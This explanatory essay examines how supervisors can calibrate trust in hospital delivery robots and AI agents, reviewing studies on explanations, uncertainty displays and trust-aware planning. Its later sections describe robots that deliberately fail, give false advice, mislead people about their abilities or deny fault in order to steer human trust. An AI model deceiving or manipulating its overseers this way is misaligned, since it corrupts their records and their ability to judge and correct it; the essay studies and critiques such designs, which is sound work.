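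A near miss on a British railway in May 2015 seems to belong mainly to the first kind. A maintenance team near Doncaster had walked back along the line while trains were running, without incident. After lunch they assumed they could do it again, and a train nearly hit them. The whole team agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. One safe walk was very little evidence that the next would be safe. Even if one walk in ten led to a near miss, the first would go well nine times out of ten. A robot's supervisor can make the same mistake after hearing that an unwatched delivery arrived safely.

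Cars with supervised driving systems, which steer and brake while the driver remains responsible, are closer to the second kind. Suppose such a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. A driver who is 99.9% confident that the next hour will go well has perfectly calibrated trust. Assuming that watching the road would prevent a serious crash, she should still watch if she would give up more than 1,000 hours of free attention to avoid one, as most people probably would.

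Occasional glances would not be enough. If the driver has three seconds to react to an error and glances at the road every ten seconds, she will see only about 30% of errors in time. She therefore has to watch almost continuously for something that hardly ever happens, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for more than half an hour. A driver who looks at her phone is watching too little by any plausible standard. But if her attention drifts after two uneventful hours, much of the fault lies with a design that depends on her constant attention.

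A similar problem arises with software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer, for example by editing files and running commands. An agent may ask the user to approve each action. Suppose it asks 200 times a day and one of those actions is harmful. A user who reads every request carefully should approve 99.5% of them, while a user who doesn't read them and approves everything has an approval rate of 100%. These rates are almost the same, so a high approval rate is poor evidence of complacency, just as a low rate of interruptions is.

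The user's attention is also limited. Reading all 200 requests at 20 seconds each would take more than an hour. If only ten of the actions would be hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending a message, she could read those carefully in under four minutes and let the rest go through. She would check far fewer actions than a user who clicked through all 200, but she would probably supervise better. People can approve requests without reading them, much as they can fill in Bainbridge's log without taking in what they write.

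## How a supervisor can find out whether the robot knows more

A supervisor who sees the robot turn west can look up how its earlier surprises turned out, ask it for its reasons, or have somebody check the corridor. Looking up the record is usually quickest, but a hospital is most likely to keep an overall success rate, which is a poor guide to whether the robot is right when it does something unexpected.

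Suppose a robot has made 1,000 trips, succeeded on 950, and surprised its supervisor on 80. If all 50 failures happened on surprising trips, the robot was right in only 30 of the 80 surprises, or 37.5%. If none did, it was right in all 80. Its overall success rate is 95% either way, so the supervisor needs a separate record of how the surprising trips turned out.

### How many surprises are enough

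With the planning study's payoffs, the supervisor should let a surprising plan continue only if such plans are right at least 5/6 of the time, which means they fail at most 1/6 of the time. If the true failure rate were 1/6 or higher, the chance of n surprises in a row without a failure would be at most (5/6)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 17. So 17 surprises in a row without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1/6.

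Surprises are fairly rare, which makes the record slow to build. In the earlier invented example, about 8% of trips surprised her.

| Failure rate she wants to rule out | Surprises needed, with no failures | Trips needed to see that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 17 | about 220 |
| 5% | 59 | about 760 |
| 2% | 149 | about 1,920 |

Even a good robot will often fail to achieve a perfect run. One that is right in 95% of its surprises has only a 42% chance of getting through 17 without a failure. If the supervisor sees one failure, she can keep counting, because 27 surprises with a single failure support the same conclusion as 17 with none. The record in the earlier example, eight successes in ten detours, is weak evidence because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

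The 95% standard is also stricter than the payoffs require. If she starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after n surprises without a failure, the probability that the next one is right is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 5/6 after four surprises. She could reasonably start letting detours run at that point if the loads are easy to replace, but a hospital writing a policy for forty robots would want the longer record.

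To keep the count accurate, she should log each surprise when it happens, because after a failure she may remember an ordinary trip as a strange one. Seventeen detours around the same broken-down bed should count as roughly one surprise. A software update that changes how the robot chooses routes makes the old record much less relevant. Benk and Sokol would object that some decisions have no checkable answer to log.

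### Trips that leave no evidence

The supervisor's decisions determine what goes into the record. When she stops a detour, she doesn't find out whether it would have worked, and when she isn't watching, she learns only whether the medicines arrived.

A supervisor who stops some of a robot's detours can overestimate how often the robot is right. Suppose it attempts 100 surprising detours, of which 61 are right. She allows 50 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, and stops the other 40. She records 50 successes in 60 detours, or 83%, but that rate includes the effect of her interventions, and the robot alone would have been right 61% of the time. If she takes 83% as the robot's own rate and decides she no longer needs to intervene, she will start allowing bad detours like the 29 she stopped.

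The same problem makes undertrust harder to correct than overtrust. If she allows every detour and the robot is right 61% of the time, she will see a failure after two or three detours on average. If she stops every detour, she sees neither failures nor successes, so she could keep stopping an excellent robot for years.

The record of an unwatched trip has a different gap, because it doesn't show whether the robot's map was correct. If the map shows a bed that a porter moved hours ago, the robot takes a needless detour but still delivers the medicines, and the trip is logged as a success. Yet the robot knew less about the corridor than anyone who had walked down it. To find out whether the robot knows more than she does, the supervisor has to record whether the bed was there as well as whether the delivery arrived.

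A hospital can estimate how often the detours the supervisor would have stopped were right by letting a random sample of them go ahead, on trips where a failure does little harm, such as linen deliveries. If it lets one in five of the 40 run, it will see about two successes and six failures. Each represents five detours, so the estimate is 10 right and 30 wrong. Adding the 50 that were right among the 60 she allowed gives 60 right out of 100, close to the true 61. The sample has to be random because she would otherwise choose the detours she doubted least. Where even a small risk is unacceptable, somebody can check the east corridor after each stop instead.

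### The smallest explanation that makes the plan look best

A supervisor can ask the robot for its reasons without months of records. Planning researchers have defined fairly precisely what a useful answer would contain. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of changes to the human's model of the task that brings the robot's plan closer to being optimal in that model.

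Let π* be the robot's plan and M′ the human's model after the explanation. The explanation is complete if

C(π*, M′) = C*(M′),

where C(π*, M′) is what the robot's plan costs in the updated model and C*(M′) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that meets this condition.

Their example is a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block and drive off, so the tucking looks like wasted effort. Telling them that the robot must tuck its arm before moving is enough. The explanation can leave out the need to lower the torso, even though that is another difference between the robot's model and the person's.

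In the hospital, suppose the two models differ in three ways.

| | Supervisor's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| East corridor (100 metres) | clear | blocked by a bed |
| Fire door on the basement route (120 metres) | the robot can't open it | the robot can open it |
| Lift on the basement route | working | out of order |
| West corridor (160 metres) | clear | clear |

Chakraborti and colleagues' method starts from the supervisor's model and changes one fact at a time to search for an explanation. If the robot tells her only about the fire door, or only about the lift, the east corridor still looks best to her. If it tells her that a bed is blocking the east corridor, the west corridor becomes the best route she thinks is possible, so this one fact is the minimally complete explanation. Listing all three differences would also be complete, but longer. Listing only the differences that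 concern the robot's chosen route would be useless here, because both models agree about the west corridor.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the supervisor learns something else. If a technician mentions that the robot can now open the fire door, the basement route looks 40 metres shorter than the detour, and she is puzzled again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the robot's model and the supervisor's could undo it. Here, a monotonic explanation would mention both the bed and the broken lift.

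Their method assumes that the robot knows the supervisor's model and that she can plan as well as the robot can. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, notes the further difficulty that several explanations may be equally short, and that people value some of them more than others.

The supervisor can avoid some of these problems by asking a more specific question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that turns the user's question into a constraint on the planning problem. If she asks why the robot didn't go east, the robot looks for the best plan that uses the east corridor and reports that there isn't one. She then knows that they disagree about the east corridor, and the robot hasn't had to guess what she believes.

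### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

In Chakraborti and colleagues' method, every change to the human's model has to agree with the robot's model, even if that model is wrong about the building. If the bed was moved hours ago and the map still shows it, the robot will give the same explanation, and the west corridor will look just as sensible. They mention that the human could dispute an explanation, and that the discussion might lead to a correction to the robot's model. For that to happen, she needs evidence that didn't come from the robot.

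The robot's explanation may prove little. In the earlier example, after the turn west, there was a 72% chance that the blockage was real, a 20% chance that the map was wrong and an 8% chance that the robot had a different goal, such as an extra stop. Suppose a robot with a wrong map would report a bed in the way as reliably as a robot that had met one, while a robot with an extra stop would report the stop. A report of a bed then rules out the extra stop and raises the chance of a real blockage to 72/92, or about 78%. This is still below 5/6 (about 83%), so on the planning study's payoffs the supervisor should stop the robot unless she can check.

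This also assumes that the robot reports its reasons honestly, which she can't tell from the explanation alone.

People do not seem to discount explanations enough for either problem. In Kox and colleagues' military mission, an explanation protected trust equally well whether it was true or false. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which covers research on large language models, reports that people tend to trust fluent, well-structured text whether or not it is accurate, and that they trust answers with references even when the references are invented. UC Irvine (2025) describes research led by Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated how accurate these models' answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

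An explanation is still useful because it gives the supervisor something definite to check. Without one, she knows only that the robot might have information she lacks. Once the robot reports a bed in the east corridor, she can probably settle the matter by looking at the camera.

### Better discrimination or just less trust

An explanation or a warning can help people tell the machine's good decisions from its bad ones, or it can make them accept more or fewer of both. Only the first effect helps regardless of the stakes. Experiments can distinguish the two effects only if they measure how often people accept good and bad decisions separately, and many don't.

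In 2016, Wang, Pynadath and Hill reported that automatically generated explanations from a simulated robot improved both trust and the human-robot team's performance. Later results are more mixed. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to a system's capability, and concluded that the way researchers measured calibration often made the effects of an aid hard to interpret. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see more of how a model worked became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

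Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, counted good and bad advice separately. Their 400 online participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model, and could change their answer. The researchers selected the advice so that about half of it was wrong on the logic questions. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's least certain words highlighted, or an argument that left them to work out the final answer.

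The first two columns of figures below show how often participants changed a logic answer to match advice that disagreed with it. The last two show what a supervisor would earn if she accepted right and wrong detours at those rates and 61% of the robot's surprising detours were right. They use the payoffs from the planning study and from the invented case of a patient who urgently needs a drug.

| Aid | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Points per detour, planning study | Points per detour, urgent drug |
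|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 16 | −60 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 29 | −50 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 29 | −78 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 32 | −69 |

Highlighting mostly made people follow less advice, both good and bad. It would help a supervisor in the planning study but hurt her in the urgent case. The reminder would help in both cases, because it seems to have made people better at telling good advice from bad. Even so, none of the four groups did this well enough to beat a simple rule. The supervisor would do better to stop every detour in the planning study, which earns 50 points, and to allow every detour in the urgent case, which averages −17.

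The reminder's success is also doubtful. It was the same on good and bad advice, so it could help people tell them apart only by making them think harder or check more. The improvement in telling good advice from bad was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it was the only significant improvement among 12 such comparisons and did not appear in the bean task, so it could easily be chance.

On the beans, participants' average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% afterwards. If they had always kept the closer estimate, their own or the model's, the average error would have been 29.0%. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one. A supervisor who feels surer after hearing the robot's reasons should not take that feeling as evidence that their decision about the robot is right.

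### Telling people about limitations and uncertainty

A hospital could also tell supervisors in advance where the robot tends to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and an AI system that looked for skin cancer in photographs. Everyone rated their trust in 15 predictions. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unconfident predictions, and one saw both. A fifth group saw both and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

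The examples made little difference, whether confident or not. Learning about the limitation changed people's ratings of individual predictions, but it changed how close those ratings were to the system's measured performance in only about half of the analyses. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the groups, learning about it had no lasting effect on people's answers to a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole.

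Ventura and colleagues found that the set of photographs people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their ratings of individual predictions were, while what they had learned beforehand explained about 3%. They take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But they measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the system's performance on that set, so it would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same rating. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so people may have noticed much less than the 31% suggests.

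Participants' trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 predictions, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Like a supervisor who stops every detour, participants gained experience with the system but never found out when it was right. The study also compared average trust with average performance, so somebody who rated every prediction 70% could have looked well calibrated without being able to tell a good prediction from a bad one.

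Displays of uncertainty are meant to help a supervisor judge individual cases. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) tested displays of two kinds of uncertainty on 240 people, one due to randomness in the data and the other to gaps in what the model had learned. For a delivery robot, these might come from a noisy sensor reading and a corridor missing from its map. Showing either kind made people rely on the system less, which is useful only if they had been relying on it too much.

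Showing people more detail about a system's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked a language model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking individual words or parts of words, the most detailed level, made people agree with the model more often. Marking relations between things, a less detailed level, made them check fewer facts for themselves. A supervisor might similarly look at a coloured confidence bar instead of the camera, which would be a mistake if the bar and the detour were both based on the same old map.

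Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories and online surveys, and Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96 papers. A later exception is *Missing Pieces* (2024), by Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, who gave 51 drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. Before using it, drivers shown a range of possible earnings trusted it more (4.2 out of 5) than those shown only weekly and hourly averages (3.3). The researchers had expected ranges to reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible. The advantage disappeared when the tool worded the same ranges more cautiously, as what a driver would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

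None of the drivers had any evidence about the tool's accuracy at that point, so the difference was a shift in trust. Once they were using the tool, drivers were more willing to keep relying on it on days when its estimate had not been too high, even at the same level of trust. But 18 of the 51 drivers dropped out before the end, and the researchers counted anyone who missed the next day's survey as having stopped relying on the tool, when some of them may just have been tired of surveys.

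### Independent checks and practice

Because these aids are unreliable, the supervisor will often do better to check the robot's claim directly. After the robot reports the bed, there is a 78% chance that the blockage is real. Suppose a camera with a poor view shows an obstruction 95% of the time when the corridor is blocked and 10% of the time when it is clear. If the camera shows an obstruction, the chance of a real blockage rises to about 97%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 16%. Either result is enough to decide what she should do in the planning study.

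She should also form her own view before she reads the robot's explanation. Bo and colleagues had all participants answer before seeing the advice, and note that this may itself have made them rely on it less. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which committing to an answer first reduced overreliance. The supervisor could simply note whether she thinks the east corridor is blocked, and why. If her only reason is last month's floor plan, she will see that she has little evidence to weigh against a sensor reading from a minute ago.

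When a robot expresses doubt, this may be useful mainly as a prompt to check. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure" motivate people to verify an answer. They report benefits for user experience from an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, but a hospital would also need to know whether people caught more mistakes.

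Practice on detours with known results avoids the feedback problem, because a simulator can show what would have happened if the supervisor had decided differently. Suppose she decides which of 40 simulated detours to stop, 20 of them bad. Afterwards she learns the result of each one, and the hospital learns how many good and bad detours she allowed. If she stops 16 of the 20 bad ones, the true rate at which she stops bad detours is probably between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but the hospital might learn less from a year of ordinary logs.

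The practice has to resemble the job. If half the simulated detours fail, she may expect as many to fail on the ward and stop too many good ones, so the hospital should tell her how common failures really are. The simulator also needs to include the failures that matter, such as a missing flight of steps, so somebody has to have thought of them. Ventura and colleagues' results suggest that a couple of examples are not enough, although their participants only looked at examples and didn't practise making decisions.

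### Robots that ask when they are unsure

A robot can save the supervisor some of this work by asking for help when it has low confidence in its plan. She then also has more reason to trust the plan when it doesn't ask. Suppose that out of 100 surprising detours, 61 of them right, the robot asks for help on 30 of the 39 wrong ones and 6 of the right ones. Its plan is then right in 6 of the 36 cases where it asks (17%) and in 55 of the 64 where it doesn't (86%, just above 5/6). She can let those 64 detours run and give her attention to the other 36.

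With these figures, the robot has to ask about at least 28 of the 39 bad detours for the supervisor to stop checking the detours it doesn't ask about. If it asked about only 20, the detours it didn't ask about would be right 74% of the time, and she would have to go back to checking them. She can find out whether the robot asks about enough of the bad detours by keeping separate records for the detours it asks about and those it doesn't.

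The robot also needs a way to detect uncertainty that isn't apparent from its plan. The skin-cancer system gave each prediction a reliability score based on how closely the photograph resembled those it had learned from. In one of Ventura and colleagues' examples, the system scored a lesion's likelihood of cancer at 98 out of 100, but gave that prediction a reliability score of only 11. A delivery robot could similarly report how long ago its sensors last confirmed each part of its map. It would then ask for help before relying on a blockage it had recorded that morning. The robot would have no such record for a staircase that had never been on its map, so the supervisor would still need to know where the stairs are.

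## Robots that plan around their supervisor's trust

A robot that asks for help when it is unsure gives its supervisor information about the task. Some robots also choose actions for their effect on her trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot, for example, takes the expected route until trust is high. The same kind of planning can lead a robot to fail on purpose to lower trust. In both cases, the supervisor learns less from watching the robot. If a delivery robot keeps to the east corridor all week so that she will accept a detour on Friday, she can infer little about the detour from the week's deliveries.

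### Trust as a hidden quantity

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning a series of actions when the planner can't observe something important. In their trust-POMDP, the robot can't observe a person's trust, which is represented on a scale from 1 to 7. It gives each level of trust a probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward for the team. Some of those actions may be useful mainly because they reveal or change the person's trust.

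The task was to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object herself.

| Result | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot needs a model of how trust changes and a model of how it affects behaviour. After an event e, such as a success with a bottle, trust moves on average from θ to αₑθ + βₑ. The person's belief that the robot will succeed with a given object, b, rises with θ, and

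P(she lets it continue) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure),

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

The robot can then use her behaviour to estimate her trust. Suppose it starts by assuming she is equally likely to give it a 90% or a 50% chance of success with any object. By this formula, she would let it take the glass 86% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. If she lets it take the glass, the probability that she has the higher level of trust rises from 50% to 95%. Letting it take the can would raise that probability to 75%, and letting it take a bottle would raise it to only 53%, since a dropped bottle does no harm.

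This inference assumes the supervisor is paying attention. If she were distracted, the robot would mistake her distraction for trust. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) estimate a supervisor's engagement separately from her trust in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, which should help the robot distinguish the two.

Chen and colleagues fitted their models to data from 222 online participants. Including trust improved the prediction of people's choices only slightly, raising the log-likelihood from −156.40 to −153.37, even though it gave the model more parameters to adjust.

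### The table-clearing experiments

They then compared the trust-POMDP with a robot that planned as if people's willingness to let it continue never changed. That robot went for the glass first because it was worth the most. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last.

Among 201 people who watched videos online, those with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot, the reductions were 100% and 71%. The teams' total rewards were significantly higher in both experiments. However, average trust developed similarly with both robots, so the benefit seems to have come from the timing of the robot's reach for the glass.

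The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake. Moving three bottles safely is also weak evidence that a robot can hold a wine glass, because a robot that breaks every glass it touches could have moved the bottles just as safely.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also calculated what the robot should do if it knew that it would drop the glass nine times in ten. An attempt would average 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 3 = −7.8 points, so the person should take the glass herself. The robot's best plan was to reach for the glass first, when her trust was lowest and she was most likely to intervene.

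The robot's plan changed when it was allowed to fail deliberately and the reward for a bottle was cut to 0.3. It reached for the can first to find out how much the supervisor trusted it. If she intervened, it went on to the glass. If she let it continue, it failed with the bottles on purpose so that she would probably stop it when it reached for the glass.

With the lower reward, the robot loses at most 0.9 points by failing with all three bottles, so failing raises its expected total reward if it makes the supervisor about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. With the original reward, the robot would have lost up to 3 points and needed an increase of about 38 percentage points.

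Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues concluded that maximum trust does not always give the best team performance. This conclusion is hard to dispute for a robot that drops nine glasses in ten, but the difference of 0.29 points is less than the value of one bottle. The deliberate failures happened only in simulation, and the model's estimates of how failures affect trust came from real people who had no particular reason to think a failure was deliberate.

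Chen and colleagues considered deliberate failure because their robot arm could not speak. If it could tell its supervisor that it usually drops wine glasses, and she believed it and let it handle everything else, the team would earn 2.9 points. Her trust would also be more accurate, because she would doubt the robot only with the glass. A staged failure makes her doubt the robot with bottles, which it handles well, so that she will also doubt it with glasses. The model represents trust as a single number, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

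The effect of a staged failure may not last either. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot and bet on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability. A robot that worked with the same supervisor every day might have to stage repeated failures to keep her trust low.

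### What the robot assumes about people

Whether a robot manipulates trust can depend on how it expects a distrustful person to behave. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scanned for danger and advised the person whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Good advice raised her trust, and bad advice lowered it by more. The probability that she followed the advice equalled her trust.

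Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what a supervisor does when she doesn't follow the robot's recommendation. In the disuse model she uses her own judgement, and in the reverse-psychology model she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

A robot that assumed reverse psychology gave false advice when her trust was low. If it detected a threat, it told her not to wear the gear, expecting her to put it on. Very low trust was about as useful to this robot as very high trust, and when her trust was middling, the robot sometimes tried to lower it. A robot that assumed disuse never manipulated her.

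To discourage manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its advice proved right. The bonus at site k was 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)), or about 30 points at the first site and 0.04 at the last. The robot then gave honest advice in most situations, but it still manipulated the person at the last site, where it had no future trust to gain. The table gives average task scores, excluding the bonus, for an accurate robot and a person whose trust started at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

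| Robot assumes | Person actually uses | Score without bonus | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | −833 |
| Reverse psychology | Her own judgement | −809 | −763 |
| Her own judgement | Her own judgement | −711 | −713 |
| Her own judgement | Reverse psychology | −878 | −877 |

Manipulation helped the team if people did the opposite of what the robot said, and hurt it if they made their own decisions. The simulation can't show which is more common because it involved no real people. A hospital would be safer assuming that its supervisors make their own decisions, especially because a supervisor who caught the robot lying might stop using it.

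### Exploiting the assumption that a robot's actions are rational

Guo and colleagues' robot shares the person's goal, but *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) considers robots whose goals differ from the person's. People often assume that a robot is simply doing what is best for its own goal, and they infer that goal from its actions. A robot that accounts for this can choose actions that mislead them.

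In one example, a person and a robot are setting a table. Each wants more plates on it but would prefer the other to carry them. The robot can carry two plates but brings only one. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for it and fetches two herself. If she had considered that the robot might be misleading her, and had been fairly confident that carrying was easy for it, it would have brought four plates over two trips. Misleading her raises the robot's score from 2.4 to 2.8 and lowers hers from 4 to 2.

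Misleading people can also benefit them. In a simulation of two agents pushing a table, the robot first pulled it the wrong way, which led the simulated person to do more of the work, and both did better on their objectives. Losey and Sadigh suggest that this could help in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do.

In another experiment, ten people balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it on purpose. They did more of the balancing than with a robot that always helped, but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. They also tended to conclude, wrongly, that the robot's goal was not to keep it upright. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well, so a person may feel she understands a robot even while it is misleading her.

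This is a problem for a supervisor who uses Bayes' rule to interpret a detour. If the robot also considers what she will conclude from a turn west, her estimates of how often good and bad maps lead to that turn could be badly wrong.

More recent work uses unpredictability to influence people. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive a simulated car while a robot car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three controllers. When the robot car was predictable and accommodating, people learned to block it. An unpredictable version made them give way, but their median trust in it was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the predictable one. A version that switched between the two styles was about as effective at making people give way and had a median trust of 3. Mun and colleagues see this as preserving trust, although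 3 is below the midpoint of the scale. The approach would be counterproductive with a supervisor, who needs to know what a good plan looks like in order to spot mistakes.

### The dispute over managing trust

The case for managing trust is that a supervisor who distrusts a good robot watches it when she could be doing something else and stops plans that would have worked. Everything a robot does affects her trust anyway, so a robot that ignored this would affect it by accident. A sensible new employee might also start with the bottles.

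Critics can object that the supervisor's trust comes from behaviour she expected, and the robot then relies on that trust for behaviour she never assessed. She has seen many deliveries by the east corridor, but the robot now needs her to accept one by the west corridor. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, treats the question of how to guarantee that robots don't create undeserved trust as unsolved.

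Their other objection is that a deliberate failure deceives her. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says robots can be problematic if their processes involve deception or violate Kant's requirement of respect for humanity. On a Kantian view, saving the wine glass doesn't by itself justify tricking the person who is supposed to make the decision.

People also disagree about whether one team member should mislead another for the team's benefit. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about this in a search-and-rescue setting. In one scenario, the real reason for an odd route was rubble in several places, but it was quicker to say, falsely, that a single door was blocked. Overall, most participants were clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. They were more comfortable with it when the misled teammate was a robot.

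### If the robot's model is correct

Suppose the delivery robot is right that a bed blocks the east corridor. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's study, people watched the robot about 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. If the robot raises the supervisor's trust from the lowest level to the highest, she saves a lot of time and the medicines still arrive. The objection about unassessed behaviour then matters little in practice, but she has been lucky, because a robot with a bad map could have earned her trust in the same way.

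Deliberate failure is harder to defend, even here. If the robot can detect that it's unable to hold a glass, it could report this or show a warning light instead. Staged failures also distort the supervisor's records. If a robot fails on purpose in 5% of its tasks and by accident in 2%, about seven in ten of the failures in her log are staged, and a technician could waste days looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

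The supervisor may also find out that the robot dropped a bottle on purpose. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) distinguishes failures of ability from failures of integrity, such as breaking rules or promises. The drop looks like a failure of ability until she learns that it was deliberate. The 2024 book suggests that people may be much more critical of a robot that lied than of one that made an honest mistake.

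### If the robot's model is wrong

Now suppose that the robot's map leaves out the steps in the west corridor. The robot earns her trust in the east corridor, where the map is accurate, and then turns west. She watches less as her trust grows, which was useful before but is now dangerous. If she would catch the mistake whenever she was watching, the robot has a 28% chance of reaching the steps at the lowest level of trust and a 77% chance at the highest.

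Whether higher trust is better overall depends on how often the robot's map is wrong. A robot that plans as if its map were always correct will always favour less monitoring by the supervisor.

In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, a robot that assumed its own threat readings were correct preferred people to trust it. When it instead assumed that the information given to people was correct, it preferred them to use their own judgement.

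The same problem could arise at the table if the robot didn't know it usually drops glasses. It would still start with the bottles, and people would then be less likely to stop it from taking the glass. It would also have no reason to lower their trust by failing on purpose, because it wouldn't know it had a weakness to allow for.

A robot that aims to preserve trust may also learn to shift blame. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people could let a simulated robot deliver medicines on its own or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time and gave one of four responses when it failed.

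| Response after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Participants gained 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed and gained 30 for steering it themselves. Sending the robot earned only 12.5 points on average, yet people with high trust nearly always sent it. Their trust was too high, at least judged by points, and denial was best at preserving it. However, steering also took effort, and the estimates come from only 16 people. The researchers recommend denial only when it is true, but a robot with a wrong map could mistakenly blame the hospital's room information.

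The case for managing trust is therefore strongest when somebody other than the robot has checked its model and failures do little harm. A robot delivering linen along corridors that a porter inspected that morning might qualify, but one carrying urgent drugs during building works would not.

### Honest ways to lower trust

A robot can lower excessive trust without pretending to fail by asking for help with tasks it is likely to get wrong. What it asks for also has to depend on the task. Mangalindan and colleagues tested a trust-aware version of their grocery-shelf robot with 18 people. Its median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked for help. On hard trials, however, it asked only when the probability of high supervisor trust was below about 0.73.

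That figure follows from the payoffs. An attempt on a hard trial was worth 1.25 points if the supervisor allowed it, and asking for help was worth 1, so the robot did better to try if she would allow it at least 80% of the time. Her chance of allowing it reaches 80% when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. The robot's chance of success was the same whether it asked for help or not, so if it didn't ask, she could conclude that it thought she trusted it, but not that it was more confident of success than usual.

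Another approach is to give a trusting person reasons for doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this in *Adjust for Trust*, using AI advice on science questions and medical diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When people rated their trust above 8 out of 10, the assistant gave reasons its answer might be wrong. This reduced overreliance by 10–23% at those moments and improved accuracy. Giving the reasons every time worked less well. On the science questions, making trusting people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance.

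They also tried a small deception in which the assistant, when trust was low, displayed a message for ten seconds saying it was thinking while it did no extra reasoning. This had little effect on how well people used its advice.

These methods need a good measure of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust after every question, because they couldn't accurately predict very high or very low trust from behaviour during the task alone. Robots like Chen and colleagues', which have to infer trust from whether somebody intervenes, may have the same problem. A hospital robot could ask the supervisor to rate their trust now and then.

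A hospital should also tell supervisors if a robot plans around their trust, although telling them can reduce that trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied displays that vehicles use to communicate with people outside them. Participants who learned that the display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it did. If a hospital told supervisors that its robot staged failures, they might start to doubt the robot's honest messages too.

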